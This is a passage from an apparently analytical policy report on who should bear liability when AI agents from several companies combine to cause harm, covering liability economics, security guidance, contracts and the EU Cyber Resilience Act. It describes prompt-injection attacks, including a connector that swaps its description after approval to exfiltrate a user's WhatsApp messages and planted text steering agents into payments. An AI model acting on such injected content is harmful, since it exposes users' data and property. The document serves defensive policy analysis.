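### The ability to pay or insure

A company can pay for a loss if its assets or insurance cover it. A company's wealth affects whether liability will work, but does not make the company responsible for an accident. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) shows that a firm with $80,000 in assets has no more reason to guard against a $100,000 loss than an $80,000 one, because it can lose only what it has.

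A small app maker could easily be unable to pay for the damage. If the heating app froze the pipes in a thousand homes one cold weekend, at 18,000 euros per home, the damage would come to 18 million euros. The platform or the model provider is more likely to have that much money. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that if software companies have to pay for their agents' failures, they will compete on how well they can absorb losses and on the data they have for checking the agents' work. That would favour large companies over new ones.

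Insurance lets small firms cover large losses, and insurers can charge careless firms more, but they need good information to do so. An American review of insurance against hacking found that insurers lacked the data, expertise and large-scale audits they would need to do much to deter poor security. The review is cited in *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (Brown, 2023), a guide for regulators from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body.

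### What regulators can do when the grounds disagree

When one firm builds, sells and runs the whole product, all the grounds are reasons to give the duty to that firm. In the worked case, control is a reason to make the mail app's maker responsible for the false note and the heating company responsible for the boiler. General knowledge of the weakness is a reason to give a duty to the model provider, and ability to pay may be another. Cost is a reason to give a duty to the platform, and so is its ability to see both apps.

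Brown gives regulators four principles for sorting out such cases:

- Transparency concerns the information each company can give the others so that someone can find and fix a risk.
- Incentivisation concerns who has the best reason to deal with the risk, and how a regulator can strengthen that reason cheaply.
- Efficacy concerns who can deal with the risk most effectively, which may be several companies together.
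- Accountability concerns the use of contracts to divide responsibility, and the limits of doing so.

These principles add to the five grounds. Under transparency, for instance, a regulator can require a supplier to share test results, so that a company that now lacks the information to carry a duty could carry it. Brown also applies efficacy to a company that offers a model only through a limited online connection. Only that company can change the model, and it can watch for forbidden uses, so a regulator could give it the main duty. Duties such as human oversight suit the business that deploys the system, because it is closest to the people affected.

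Later work has made contracts look less adequate. In Brown's examples, a sale, a service or a shared development project connects the companies, but the makers of the mail app and the heating app have no such connection. Neumann and Singh point out that AI agents may choose their tools while running, so the supply chain can change from one request to the next, leaving little chance to negotiate terms. Brown had already warned that small customers have little power to negotiate with large suppliers.

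The focus has also moved from individual companies to their combined effects. Neumann and Singh want audits to cover the interactions between components, and Reed and colleagues note that some risks appear only when the technologies are used together. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) concludes that reducing a risk is rarely one company's job and depends on timely information from the others. This makes a shared duty more plausible but makes it harder to say how much each company should do.

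### An example with numbers

Suppose the expected loss from false notes is 1,000 euros a year, which is what a loss of 18,000 euros would average if it happened once every 18 years. Three companies can reduce it:

- The platform can label notes that come from outside the household. This costs 200 euros a year and cuts the loss to a quarter.
- The writer app can filter incoming email. This costs 300 and halves the loss.
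- The reader app can check before it acts. This costs 150 and cuts the loss to 60%.

The effects multiply, so if the platform and the writer app both act, the loss falls from 1,000 to 125 (1,000 × 1/2 × 1/4). The model provider has no useful precaution to take in this example. The total cost is the spending on precautions plus the remaining loss.

| Who acts | Remaining loss | Total cost | Total cost if the reader's measure costs 80 |
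|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Nobody | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Writer app | 500 | 800 | 800 |
| Reader app | 600 | 750 | 680 |
| Platform | 250 | 450 | 450 |
| Writer and reader | 300 | 750 | 680 |
| Platform and writer | 125 | 625 | 625 |
| Platform and reader | 150 | 500 | 430 |
| All three | 75 | 725 | 655 |

The total is lowest, at 450 euros, when only the platform acts. The reader app's measure is the cheapest, at 150 euros, but the platform's prevents 750 euros of loss for 200. Once the platform has acted, the reader app's measure would prevent only another 100 euros of loss, so it is not worth adding. If it cost 80 euros, it would be worth adding, and the lowest total would be 430 euros. Having everyone act is the safest arrangement, but it never gives the lowest total.

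Liability can fail to produce the best result even when the liable company acts sensibly. If the writer app's maker alone must pay for the loss, it will spend 300 to avoid 500 in losses, and the total cost will be 800. If the maker instead paid the platform between 200 and 550 to act, both companies would be better off and the total would fall to 450. But the platform would have to be willing to negotiate with one app maker among thousands.

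Dividing the loss equally can be worse, even though it looks fair. With four equal shares, including one for the model provider, each company expects to pay 250. The platform's measure would cost 200 but reduce its share by only 187.50. The writer app would spend 300 to save 125, and the reader app would spend 150 to save 100. Nobody acts, so the total stays at 1,000.

If the model provider no longer shares the loss, each of the three remaining shares is about 333 euros. The platform then saves 250 euros by spending 200, so it acts. It needs to bear about 27% of the loss before acting is worthwhile. The example shows that making another company share the loss can make everyone less careful. It does not show that model providers should always escape liability, because in the example they can do nothing useful.

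A small chance of having to pay has the same effect as a small share of the liability. If the platform were liable for all the harm but victims sued successfully only a quarter of the time, its measure would again save it 187.50, which is too little to make it act. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* argues more generally that a business bearing only part of the harm will check its AI too little. In this example, that matters most for the platform, because its measure prevents the most harm.

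When the reader app's measure costs 80, no division of the loss gets both companies to act. Once the platform has acted, the reader app's maker must bear more than 80% of the loss for its own measure to save it money. Once the maker has acted, the platform must bear more than 44%. Those shares add up to more than 100%. A rule can solve the problem by requiring the platform to act and leaving the remaining loss with the maker. The maker would then spend 80 to save 100, and the total would be 430.

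### Rules in advance and liability afterwards

Shavell's case for using both tools starts from a firm that can spend money on care. Let *x* be what it spends, *p(x)* the chance of an accident and *h* the harm an accident would do. Society wants the firm to minimise *x + p(x)h*, the cost of care plus the expected harm. Let *q* be the chance that a victim sues, and *y* the firm's assets. A liable firm will minimise *x + p(x) · q · min(h, y)*, because it pays only when someone sues and never more than it owns. The argument then runs as follows:

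1. Care lowers the chance of an accident, and firms that could do more harm should spend more on it.
2. Each firm knows how much harm it could do, but the regulator knows only how the amounts vary across firms.
3. A rule set in advance must therefore be the same for everyone. It makes the least dangerous firms spend too much and lets the most dangerous spend too little.
4. Liability lets each firm use its own knowledge. But the firm will spend too little if victims might not sue or if the harm could exceed its assets.
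5. A rule that firms must meet before they operate does not depend on lawsuits or on their assets.

A modest rule combined with liability will therefore often do better than either alone. The rule sets a minimum, and liability gives the more dangerous firms a reason to exceed it. The rule can then be less strict than it would be alone, which saves the safer firms some money.

Shavell illustrates this with firms that could each cause between 10,000 and 100,000 dollars of harm. With a rule alone, the best standard requires every firm to spend 86.12 dollars on care. When firms can always pay for the harm and victims always sue, adding a rule to liability has no benefit. If firms have assets of 80,000 dollars and a 90% chance of being sued, the best standard alongside liability is 70 dollars, and most firms choose to spend more. With assets of 70,000 dollars and a 65% chance, the best standard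 rises to 76 dollars. With assets of 60,000 dollars and a 50% chance, it is 86.12 dollars, the same as with a rule alone, so liability adds nothing.

The variants of the worked case fall at different points on this scale. A business that loses 40,000 euros to a false invoice will notice quickly and has a good reason to sue. A family with burst pipes will notice too, but may not know which company to sue. The rejected applicant will probably never learn that anything happened. Liability can do very little for her, so a rule set in advance matters most in her case.

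Firms may also misjudge their own risk. Shavell extends the model to a regulator that has information firms lack, and finds that a rule is more useful when firms underestimate the danger. A small app maker, for example, probably knows less than a national security agency about how often attacks using planted text succeed. Another paper, *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983), adds administrative cost to the comparison. Rules cost money to administer every year, while liability costs mostly arise after someone is harmed.

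### Three difficulties

Shavell already accounts for firms that cannot pay, but he treats their assets as fixed. An app maker can choose to keep little money in the company, or shut it down after an accident. The scan described earlier found that many connector servers on the internet disappear within days. A law could require insurance, but insurers may refuse small firms. It could also hold a wealthier business partner liable, such as the platform, but a platform that is liable for its apps may admit fewer of them.

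Unknown costs are a more serious difficulty. *The Economics of Strict Liability* sets out Rizzo's view that the search for the cheaper cost avoider is illusory, because technology changes and social cost has no objective measure. He would have courts apply strict liability, which offers certainty without requiring them to identify that party. The numerical example gives his view some support, since changing the price of one measure from 150 to 80 euros altered the best combination. But a regulator does not always need exact figures. With the original prices, the platform remains the best party to act until its measure costs 500 euros, two and a half times the assumed price.

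Strangers also have trouble coordinating. Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa (2007), in *Least-Cost Avoidance*, study accidents that either of two parties could prevent, such as two bystanders on opposite banks of a river where someone is drowning. A court can compare their costs after the accident and make the one with the lower cost pay, but neither party knows the other's cost beforehand. Each also knows that its own care would reduce the other's chance of having to pay, so both take too little care. Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa call this a "tragedy of common safety".

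The numerical example contains a version of this. Suppose the three companies share the loss equally and the reader app's measure costs 80 euros. If the platform acts first, the reader app has no reason to add its measure, and the total cost is 450. If the reader app acts first, it spends 80 to save about 133. The platform would then have to spend 200 to save only 150, so it does not act, and the total cost is 680. Sharing the loss equally does not determine which company should act first.

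Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa favour fines for breaking a rule because a party then pays for its own failure whether or not an accident follows. They assume an ideal regulator, but admit that firms may influence the real regulators that oversee them. They also consider letting a party that takes a precaution recover its cost from others who benefit. This could suit a platform, which already has terms with every app maker and could include the cost of labelling records in its fees.

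## Voluntary guidance: secure by design and shared responsibility

Besides legislatures, security agencies and industry groups also set rules in advance, by publishing advice on building and running software. Since May 2026, some of this advice has dealt directly with AI agents that use other companies' tools. Companies aren't fined for ignoring it, but it matters to the case of the frozen pipes because it records what specialists think each company should do, and a court may later use it to decide what a careful company would have done.

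The advice rests on two different ideas. Under secure by design, the maker of a product takes responsibility for how safe its customers are, including when they keep the default settings. Under shared responsibility, supplier and customer divide the security work, usually by layer of the stack. If a family accepts a risky default setting and comes to harm, a supporter of secure by design would ask why the maker chose it, while someone applying shared responsibility would first ask whose job the setting was.

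### The maker's responsibility for outcomes

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends American government networks and advises industry, says it began its secure by design campaign in April 2023 with a white paper, *Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk*. It wrote the paper with other American agencies and agencies from several allied countries. The agencies argued that software makers should take ownership of their customers' security outcomes, be radically open and accountable about security problems, and give senior leaders the job of achieving this.

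The first of these principles is the most demanding. Many makers used to ship products with their protections off and publish a "hardening guide" that told customers how to turn them on. The white paper proposed shipping products in their safe state instead, with a "loosening guide" that explains the risks of relaxing it. ServiceNow's default doesn't follow this principle, because it grouped agents into one team and so let a low-level user's ticket steer an administrator's agents. Under the white paper's approach, the company would have shipped narrow teams and explained the risks of widening them.

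The principle is harder to apply to the frozen pipes. The mail app, the heating app, the platform and the model each have a maker, and the same family is a customer of all four. Each maker could truthfully say that it owned the outcomes of its own product. The white paper was about makers and their customers, and it gives little help when the outcome depends on several makers.

### The pledge and what came of it

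In May 2024 CISA turned the principles into a pledge. Signatories promised a good-faith effort, with measurable progress within a year, towards seven goals. The Record's *These major software firms took CISA’s secure-by-design pledge* lists them:

- wider use of multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity besides a password;
- an end to default passwords;
- the removal of entire categories of vulnerability;
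- more customers installing security patches;
- a published policy for people who want to report a vulnerability;
- fuller data in vulnerability reports;
- better information for customers about intrusions.

The pledge was easy to sign because CISA let each company decide how to meet a goal and how to demonstrate it, and a company could start with a few products and publish a plan for the rest. ITPro's *Nearly 70 software vendors sign up to CISA’s cyber resilience program* pointed out that the goals were not legally binding and that CISA would have little recourse if signatories picked the ones they liked. CISA did not plan to use even the mild sanction of taking laggards off the list. Six months into the pledge, CISA official Jack Cable told The Record that this was because he thought the pledge's value lay in speeding up small improvements.

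CISA reported that the number of signatories grew from 68 at the start to more than 250, and *CISA Pledge Adds Vendor Review Signal* (2026), a page from the security consultancy Bright Defense, put it at 367 by June 2026. There is less evidence of what the signatories did. Companies told The Record after six months that they had made significant improvements. CISA's director at the time singled out Google's work on the pledge's goals and Microsoft's Secure Future Initiative, a company-wide security programme. CISA's *Secure by Design Progress Reports* collects the companies' own accounts, with a notice that the agency endorses none of them. The companies' accounts may well be accurate, but they are self-reported, and firms that cared about security were probably the most likely to sign, so the accounts cannot show how much the pledge changed.

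Full compliance with CISA's *Secure by Design Pledge* would have done little for the family. The pledge is for makers of enterprise software and excludes hardware, so a household assistant and a boiler controller are at the edge of its scope. Its goals also concern break-ins, but the outsider in the worked case stole no password and used no unpatched flaw. The third goal, reducing whole categories of vulnerability, comes closest because prompt injection is one of them, but it works for those that engineers know how to remove, such as SQL injection. Variant (a), the misread date, involves no security weakness. Better intrusion records, another of the goals, might have helped the family afterwards by showing where the note came from.

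Bob Lord and Lauren Zabierek, the senior advisers who ran the campaign, resigned in April 2025 under the Trump administration's deferred resignation offer, and Cybersecurity Dive described the campaign's future as in doubt. TechCentral.ie's *CISA’s Secure by Design initiative in limbo after key leaders resign* (2025) adds that companies had been urging the agency to scale it back. By June 2026 CISA had lost about a third of its staff, according to Bhakta's *One Year After DOGE Cuts, Cybersecurity Agency Struggles Over Staffing* (2026). In its new four-year strategy, CISA promises deeper partnerships and a more proactive defence of government networks and critical infrastructure, but Geller's *CISA promises proactive defense in new strategic plan* (2026) describes an agency still recovering from the cuts.

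Work on secure by design has continued outside government. In July 2026 the Center for Internet Security (CIS) and SAFECode updated a guide for judging whether a software maker's practices are secure by design, and CIS (2026) says that it now covers AI more fully. Assessors and customers can use the guide as well as developers, so it offers the outside check that the pledge lacked. In November Lord and Zabierek founded a nonprofit, the Software Safety Institute. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *CISA's former Secure by Design chiefs launch their own software safety organization* that they want to develop their government work further. Zabierek and Lord (2026) argue in *Introducing the Software Safety Institute* that responsibility should rest with whoever is best placed to prevent harm, "which means the makers of software". This is close to Calabresi's idea of the cheapest cost avoider. In a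 software stack, though, four parties could count as "the makers".

### The British codes and the ETSI standard

Britain has published two voluntary codes. The Software Security Code of Practice of May 2025 contains 14 principles for companies that sell software, covering design, the security of the build process, maintenance and communication with customers. Under the code, vendors should follow secure-by-design and secure-by-default principles throughout development, know what their software consists of and assess the risk of its third-party components. The principle on components would cover a faulty code library inside the heating app, but it does not obviously cover the mail app, which is not part of the heating app and only writes to the same store.

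The Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI, published in January 2025, addresses the subject more directly. Its 13 principles run from design to the disposal of old models and data, and it assigns its provisions to groups such as developers, system operators and data custodians. Developers and operators must give an AI system only the access to other systems that its function requires, and must assess the risk of that access. They must carry out due diligence on outside suppliers before working with them. The code also asks for designs that let people oversee the system. Because the code is voluntary, "must" means that a company has to do these things if it claims to follow the code.

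ETSI, a European standards body, turned the British code into a technical specification in 2025 and then into a European standard, EN 304 223. Buyers can write the standard into contracts and assessors can check products against it, but its provisions are not law. The latest intergovernmental advice on AI agents includes both texts in its reading list.

The due-diligence provision suits a company that chooses a supplier. A platform could also apply it to the apps it chooses to admit. But the heating company never chose the mail app, and may learn of it only after the accident. Unlike the software pledge, the AI code recognises people affected by an AI system they do not use. The job applicant in variant (c) is one of them, although the code gives her no claim against anyone.

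### What governments tell platforms about agents and connectors

In May 2026, six security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), joint advice for governments, critical infrastructure operators and industry. The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks that involve nothing sensitive, and never to give them broad access to critical systems.

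In the same month, the US National Security Agency (NSA) published *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), which gives advice on connectors that use the protocol. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which co-wrote the joint advice, issued interim advice in August after several incidents in which AI models did things nobody had approved. It is still preparing formal guidance, according to *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026). A platform that followed all three pieces of advice would do the following.

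| | Australian Signals Directorate and partners | NSA | NCSC, as reported by Mascellino |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default permissions | Give each agent the least access its task needs. Check permission at every request, not just at start-up. In uncertain cases, stop and refer the matter to a person. | Block each connector from any files and networks it does not need. | Block network connections by default where possible. Issue short-lived credentials limited to the task. |
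| Isolation | Separate agents by function, control what passes between them, and keep high-risk agents in their own domain. | Run each tool in a sandbox. Put agents, plugins, models and users in different trust zones. | Run higher-risk agents in robust sandboxes, apart from their supporting infrastructure where possible. |
| Third-party apps | Keep a registry and an approved list of tools and versions, and re-verify them regularly. | Treat every tool's output as untrusted input to the next. Be wary of tools that agents find for themselves. | List the connections an agent may make. Count each app authorisation as part of the damage an attacker could do. |

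The most useful rule for the worked case is the NSA's advice not to treat any tool output as trusted, even if it comes from a component that has already passed a check. Under that rule, the heating app could not trust the note about the empty house just because the family had installed the mail app. The joint advice also recommends that agents consider how far they can trust a data source when they make a decision. Neither covers how a platform should pass along the source of a note, which an agent needs in order to judge how far to trust it.

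The filters the NSA suggests would do less. The agency recommends checking the length of outputs, scanning for forbidden keywords and looking for hidden instructions. A note that the family is away until Sunday would pass all three checks. The agency also recommends checking every request against expected ranges and the context in which a tool will use the data. That might stop an impossible date, but 8 February is a valid date, as variant (a) requires.

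Much of the NSA's paper concerns gaps in the connector protocol. Services that share a client can see one another's information, and the protocol has no way to isolate them. Login is optional, and many servers keep few or no logs. A connector can also change what it does after a user approves it, often with no new approval request. In one demonstration, researchers connected a malicious server to an assistant that already had a WhatsApp connector. The server had a harmless description at installation but replaced it with a malicious one after its second use. The assistant then handed over the user's messages.

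According to its own documentation, the protocol cannot enforce consent or tool safety. TechInformed explains that this leaves the task to the makers of the assistants, the connecting software and the servers. The body that writes the protocol is easy to leave out of a list of responsible parties because it sells the family nothing and holds none of their data, yet it influences every stack that uses the protocol. If the protocol's next version required every record to carry a source, thousands of companies would have a reason to comply at once.

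Two examples in the joint advice closely resemble variant (b). In the first, an organisation gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts, and other agents come to trust its output. An attacker takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses the agent's rights to approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent did everything. In the second, several agents together produce a wrong payment or record, and nobody can easily tell which component or design choice caused it.

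The agencies conclude, as Neumann and Singh did, that examining each component separately will miss some risks. They recommend System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. An analyst starts with a loss that must not happen, such as frozen pipes, lists the control actions that could lead to it, and asks why a controller might take one of them. A standard answer is that the controller is mistaken about the state of the world. An analyst studying the family's assistant this way would identify "the heating app wrongly believes the house is empty" as a risk without anyone having to find a bug. But the analyst must be able to see the whole system, and of the four companies, only the platform comes close.

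The joint advice is less specific about who should do all this. It has chapters for developers, vendors and operators, and a platform that hosts other firms' apps can be all three. The agencies tell organisations to define legal accountability and assign responsibility for errors clearly, but do not say who should be responsible. The advice leaves more unsettled for households, because it assumes an operator with a security team. The sensible reading is that the platform should do the operator's work for the family, although the agencies do not say so.

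In October 2026, CISA, the NSA and the American standards institute NIST set out ten voluntary practices for organisations whose AI agents go out of control, covering preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*). Such practices help most after something has visibly gone wrong, but in the worked case the agent appears to be working normally until the pipes burst.

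### Shared responsibility, from cloud computing to AI

The idea of dividing security work by layer comes from cloud computing. A cloud company secures its buildings, machines and networks, and the customer's share of the work depends on what it rents. A customer that rents bare computing power has to secure its own operating system and programs. One that rents a platform for running programs has less to secure, and one that rents a finished application is mainly responsible for its own data, user accounts and settings. Amazon's summary, that it handles security "of" the cloud and the customer handles security "in" the cloud, became the standard explanation.

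The division works well when there are two parties and a visible boundary between them, but AI products have more parties, and text crosses the boundaries. Microsoft published a version for AI with three layers. In May 2026, the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group whose founders include Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, extended this to five layers in its *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0*. From top to bottom, they are business and usage, information, application, platform, and model provider. Requirements start at the top layer, for instance with a hospital's legal obligations, and pass down to the layers that support it.

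CoSAI then defines eight roles. Fitting the worked case to them is instructive.

| Role | Main tasks | Who that is in the worked case |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic platform and framework provider | Safe tool execution, sandboxing, secure handling of an agent's state | The platform |
| Application developer | Input checks, output filters, access controls | The makers of both apps |
| Data provider | Data quality, record of origin, privacy | Arguably the mail app's maker, whose notes other apps use |
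| AI system user | Following policies, reporting problems | The family |
| AI system governance | Setting rules and risk limits, planning for incidents | Nobody, unless it is the family |
| Model provider | Secure training, testing, documentation of weaknesses | The model provider |
| Model serving | Running the model securely, checking inputs and outputs | The model provider or a cloud company |
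| AI platform provider | Infrastructure, identity services, availability | The platform or a cloud company |

The governance role shows that CoSAI had companies in mind, since a family cannot reasonably appoint a risk officer, decide which classes of data its agents may keep, or hold a quarterly review. The rejected applicant in variant (c) has no role, because she neither supplies nor uses the system.

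Within this structure, CoSAI's rule is that exactly one party should be accountable for each component. Several parties may be responsible for doing parts of the work, but the accountable party answers for whether it gets done. CoSAI limits accountability to one party because, when an incident involves several suppliers, each tends to blame another and the repair stalls.

Its main example is a prompt injection against a customer-service chatbot, which makes the bot reveal personal data from a connected database. CoSAI allocates the failure like this:

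- The model provider is accountable for the model's susceptibility to such attacks and for documenting its known weaknesses.
- The platform provider is accountable for protections in the infrastructure, such as keeping customers' processes apart, that limit how far the damage spreads.
- The application developer is accountable for the guardrails, input checks and access controls that should have kept the bot away from the data.
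- The organisation that deployed the bot is accountable for classifying the data, deciding what the bot could reach, and having a plan for incidents.

This improves on four companies blaming one another, because it lists controls and names an owner for each. Model companies helped to found the group, so accepting accountability for susceptibility is a concession on their part. Since no company can yet remove the weakness, the concession is mostly a duty to test for it and disclose the results.

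### When every component works

The chatbot example lacked a control that should have kept the bot from accessing the personal data. The worked case may have no such gap, since every part may have worked as its maker specified. CoSAI asks which layer's controls failed, and each company could produce test results showing that its own had not.

One reply is that the specifications were bad. A mail app that accepts a stranger's word about where the family is is poorly designed, even if it works as intended, and its maker is accountable for the design. That is fair, and it makes the mail app's maker responsible for the date bug in variant (a). It does not settle who should have checked the note before a boiler depended on it.

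CoSAI's tables make the application developer accountable for plugins, data connections and the security of integrations. The worked case has two application developers, one on each side of the connection, so the rule of one accountable party points to both. For information that passes between agents, the agentic platform provides the controls and the developers configure them. CoSAI does not say what follows if the developers of the writing and reading apps configure them differently.

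The framework also departs from its own rule in the cases relevant here. One table assigns accountability for each kind of text that enters a prompt. Retrieved documents are the category closest to a note from a shared store. The customer is accountable for them if it runs its own infrastructure, the application developer is accountable in a finished product, and accountability is "shared" on a managed platform. Another part grades agents by how independently they act, from level 0, where the software only supplies information, to level 5, where people review its work afterwards. The user is accountable at levels 0 and 1, the application developer at levels 2 and 3, and the developer and the agentic provider together at levels 4 and 5. A heating app that adjusts the boiler without asking is at about level 4.

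Treating each handover of data as a component with its own owner can repair the rule, but somebody then has to list the handovers. If a household has ten apps that can all read and write, there are 90 possible pairings of writer and reader, and they change whenever the family installs another app. No app maker can see all the pairings, but the platform can, so it is the natural party to keep the list, whether or not it should also be the accountable owner of every handover.

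There is still a good argument for naming a single accountable party, even if the choice is slightly arbitrary. In the numerical example of the previous section, all the companies did nothing when they shared the loss equally, and naming one party avoids this. But being accountable in CoSAI's sense carries no penalty by itself, because CoSAI does not define the consequences of failure and leaves liability and remedies to regulation, contracts and companies' own policies.

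### How contracts divide the loss

Companies usually settle these consequences in contracts. An indemnity is a promise to cover the other side's losses from third-party claims. A liability cap limits what one side can owe the other. Other clauses specify who must check the product's results before anyone relies on them.

The indemnities that model companies advertise mostly cover copyright claims. From 2023, Microsoft, OpenAI and others promised to defend business customers against such claims over material their models produced. That protection is useful to a publisher, but it wouldn't help a heating company whose customer has a flooded kitchen.

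Liability caps can leave almost the whole loss with the customer. OpenAI's December 2024 consumer terms for customers outside Europe limited the company's total liability to the greater of 100 dollars or what the customer had paid in the previous twelve months. The terms also included an instruction to check the model's output for accuracy before using it. A family paying its platform 20 euros a month under a similar cap could recover at most 240 euros of its 18,000-euro loss. In the EU, product liability law overrides such a cap for the injuries and damage that the law covers.

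Checking output before use also makes less sense for an agent than for a chatbot, whose answer a person can read before acting on it. The family never saw the note, and the heating app acted on it at night. A clause that requires the customer to review output therefore demands something the product's design has made nearly impossible. Anthropic's reply to the calendar flaw, that the user had installed the tools and allowed them to run without prompts, has the same effect as such a clause, since it leaves the loss with the customer because of a choice made at installation.

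Companies do not always succeed in leaving the loss there. CoSAI cites the case of Air Canada, whose chatbot gave a grieving customer the wrong rules on bereavement fares. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own words, but a Canadian tribunal rejected this and made the airline pay 812.02 dollars. The customer had only one company to sue, because Air Canada had both sold him the ticket and run the chatbot, while the family has four companies to sue, each with its own defence.

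Platforms also write the terms between app makers and users. Apple requires the licence for every app in its store to state that the maker, not Apple, is responsible for claims by users or third parties, including product liability claims. On a household assistant with similar terms, the family would have to claim against the two app makers. Agreements with developers often add an indemnity, which requires the maker to reimburse the platform if someone sues it over the app. Where the law makes the platform pay the family first, the platform can use the indemnity to seek recourse, meaning recovery of its payment from another liable party. The indemnity is worth only as much as the maker's assets and insurance. A maker that has disappeared cannot reimburse anyone, and many connector servers disappear within days.

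CoSAI advises organisations to settle these matters in writing with each supplier, and to demand specific accountability clauses from suppliers of fully autonomous agents. A large company buying a payment agent for variant (b) can do that and ask for a higher cap on losses from false payments, whereas a family accepts the supplier's standard terms. The company can also ask for the kinds of evidence CoSAI lists, such as a summary of penetration tests from a platform provider, or records of communication between agents that act with little supervision.

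### App review

A platform can use its contracts to prevent harm, as well as to shift the loss, by making approval a condition of access. During app review, it can reject a mail app that asks for more access than it needs, or require each app to record where its notes come from. The approved list in the joint advice names specific versions of tools as well as their makers. This partly addresses the problem in the WhatsApp demonstration, because a new version isn't approved until someone has checked it. That works for software that runs on the user's device, but a connector on the maker's server can change at any time without a new version. The platform would have to continually compare the connector's descriptions and behaviour with the approved ones.

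Review also tends to examine apps one at a time. The mail app in the worked case would probably pass because it is not malicious and works as described, and the heating app would pass too. To find the problem, a reviewer would have to send the mail app a hostile email and watch what the heating app does. A platform with thousands of apps can't test every pair, but it could test each app against a small set of deliberately false records and refuse any that takes a drastic step based on one unconfirmed note. This modest requirement would also have covered variant (a).

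### People whom the contracts do not bind

A contract binds only those who agreed to it. The parent who set up the assistant accepted the platform's terms, but the neighbour downstairs, whose ceiling the water ruined, did not, so no cap in those terms limits the neighbour's claim. The same holds for the job applicant in variant (c). The companies can agree among themselves who will ultimately bear her loss, but their agreement cannot remove her claim.

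The rule also works against outsiders, because someone who is not a party to a contract usually cannot enforce its promises. OpenAI's consumer terms of December 2024 forbade customers to use output about a person for decisions with a legal or material effect on that person, and gave employment as an example. An employer who ranked the applicant in breach of that clause would have broken a promise to OpenAI, which could close the account. The applicant could not sue on the clause and would have to rely on whatever rights the general law gives her.

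The two app makers likewise have no agreement with each other, so if the heating company pays the family, it has no contract under which to ask the mail app's maker for a share. They also have little reason to make one, since they may not know about each other and the family can connect their products with two taps and disconnect them the next day.

A platform could fill this gap without any new law. A contract can give a named outsider the right to enforce it, and Apple uses this to make itself a beneficiary of the licence between each app's maker and its users. A platform could likewise have every maker promise all the others that its records will carry their true source, and let a maker harmed by a false label claim against the one who wrote it. Payment card networks already do something similar. A shopper's bank and a shop's bank may have no contract with each other, but both accept the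 network's rules, which decide which of them bears the loss from a fraudulent purchase. The network can impose those rules because banks must join it to process its cards. A dominant assistant would have the same power over app makers, but it could also use that power to exempt itself from ever paying for losses.

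## The manufacturer's duty under the EU Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) is harder to avoid than voluntary codes, which companies can ignore, or contracts, which a platform can write to leave most losses with others. It is a binding regulation that makes the manufacturers of connected hardware and software responsible for the security of their products, with fines for those that fall short. It came into force in December 2024. Manufacturers have had to report certain security problems since 11 September 2026, and most other duties apply from 11 December 2027.

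Under the Act, every product has a manufacturer who is responsible for its security. In the worked case, the family combined several companies' products, and no company manufactured the combination. How much the Act helps therefore depends on where one product ends and the next begins.

The European Commission published guidance on such questions on 27 July 2026, after consulting on a draft in March. The guidance is not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority, but according to Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) the authorities that enforce the Act will probably look to it. It is slightly unclear whether the guidance is final. *European Commission guidance on the CRA*, from the unofficial guide cyberresilienceact.eu, says it has yet to be adopted in all EU languages, while the consultancy Thomas Murray (2026) treats the text as final.

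### Who counts as a manufacturer

A manufacturer is a person or company that develops a product, or has someone else develop it, and markets it under its own name, whether or not customers pay for it. A "product with digital elements" is hardware or software that connects to a device or network, together with the remote processing it needs. Smart speakers, boiler controllers and phone apps all qualify.

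Hardware and the software needed to operate it form one product even if they reach the customer separately. The European Commission's March draft, *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026), gives the example of a fitness band and the phone app that displays its measurements. By the same reasoning, a boiler controller and the app that sets its schedule are one product.

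Whether software on its own counts as a product depends on where it runs. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains that, under the final guidance, phone apps that users download and browser extensions are products. A web application that users reach only through a browser is not a product unless it supports the functions of one.

Some apps for AI assistants count as products under the Act, and others may not. The calendar and command extensions for Claude Desktop are products because they run on the user's computer. Many other assistant apps are connectors that run on their makers' servers, and the user installs nothing. Such a connector appears to be a remote service, which the Act does not cover by itself. The makers of two mail-filing apps with the same code and the same flaw could therefore have different legal duties because one app runs on the family's computer and the other on a server.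 The family would probably never notice this difference.

According to Addleshaw Goddard, a company that combines other firms' components into a new product and sells it under its own name is the manufacturer of the whole product. If the platform sold its assistant with the mail and heating apps built in, it would have to secure the combination. In the worked case, the family chose the apps itself, so each maker is responsible only for its own product.

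### Own cloud, bought-in service or outside system

A thermostat or phone app often does much of its work on distant servers. Two questions decide whether the software on those servers is part of the product:

1. Would the product lose one of its functions without this processing?
2. Did the manufacturer design and develop the software, or have another company build it to the manufacturer's own specifications?

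If both answers are yes, the software is the product's "remote data processing", and the manufacturer must secure it like the rest of the product. Minor functions count, such as setting up a user's account. So do functions the user could perform manually, such as using an app to turn on a lamp that also has a switch. It doesn't matter who operates the servers.

If the product needs processing that another company built as a standard service, the manufacturer must treat that service much like a component. Other systems may matter to the product without being part of it.

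| Type of system | Example in the Commission's draft | What the manufacturer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Its own remote data processing | Server software that passes commands to a smart thermostat and stores the user's preferences | Meet the Act's security requirements in that software |
| Another company's service, used inside the product | Standard online storage for the books on an e-reader | Assess the risk, check the supplier and protect the product against the service's failures |
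| An outside system that the product relies on | The 5G network that a smartphone uses | Assess the risk and protect the product, with no duty to check the network operator |

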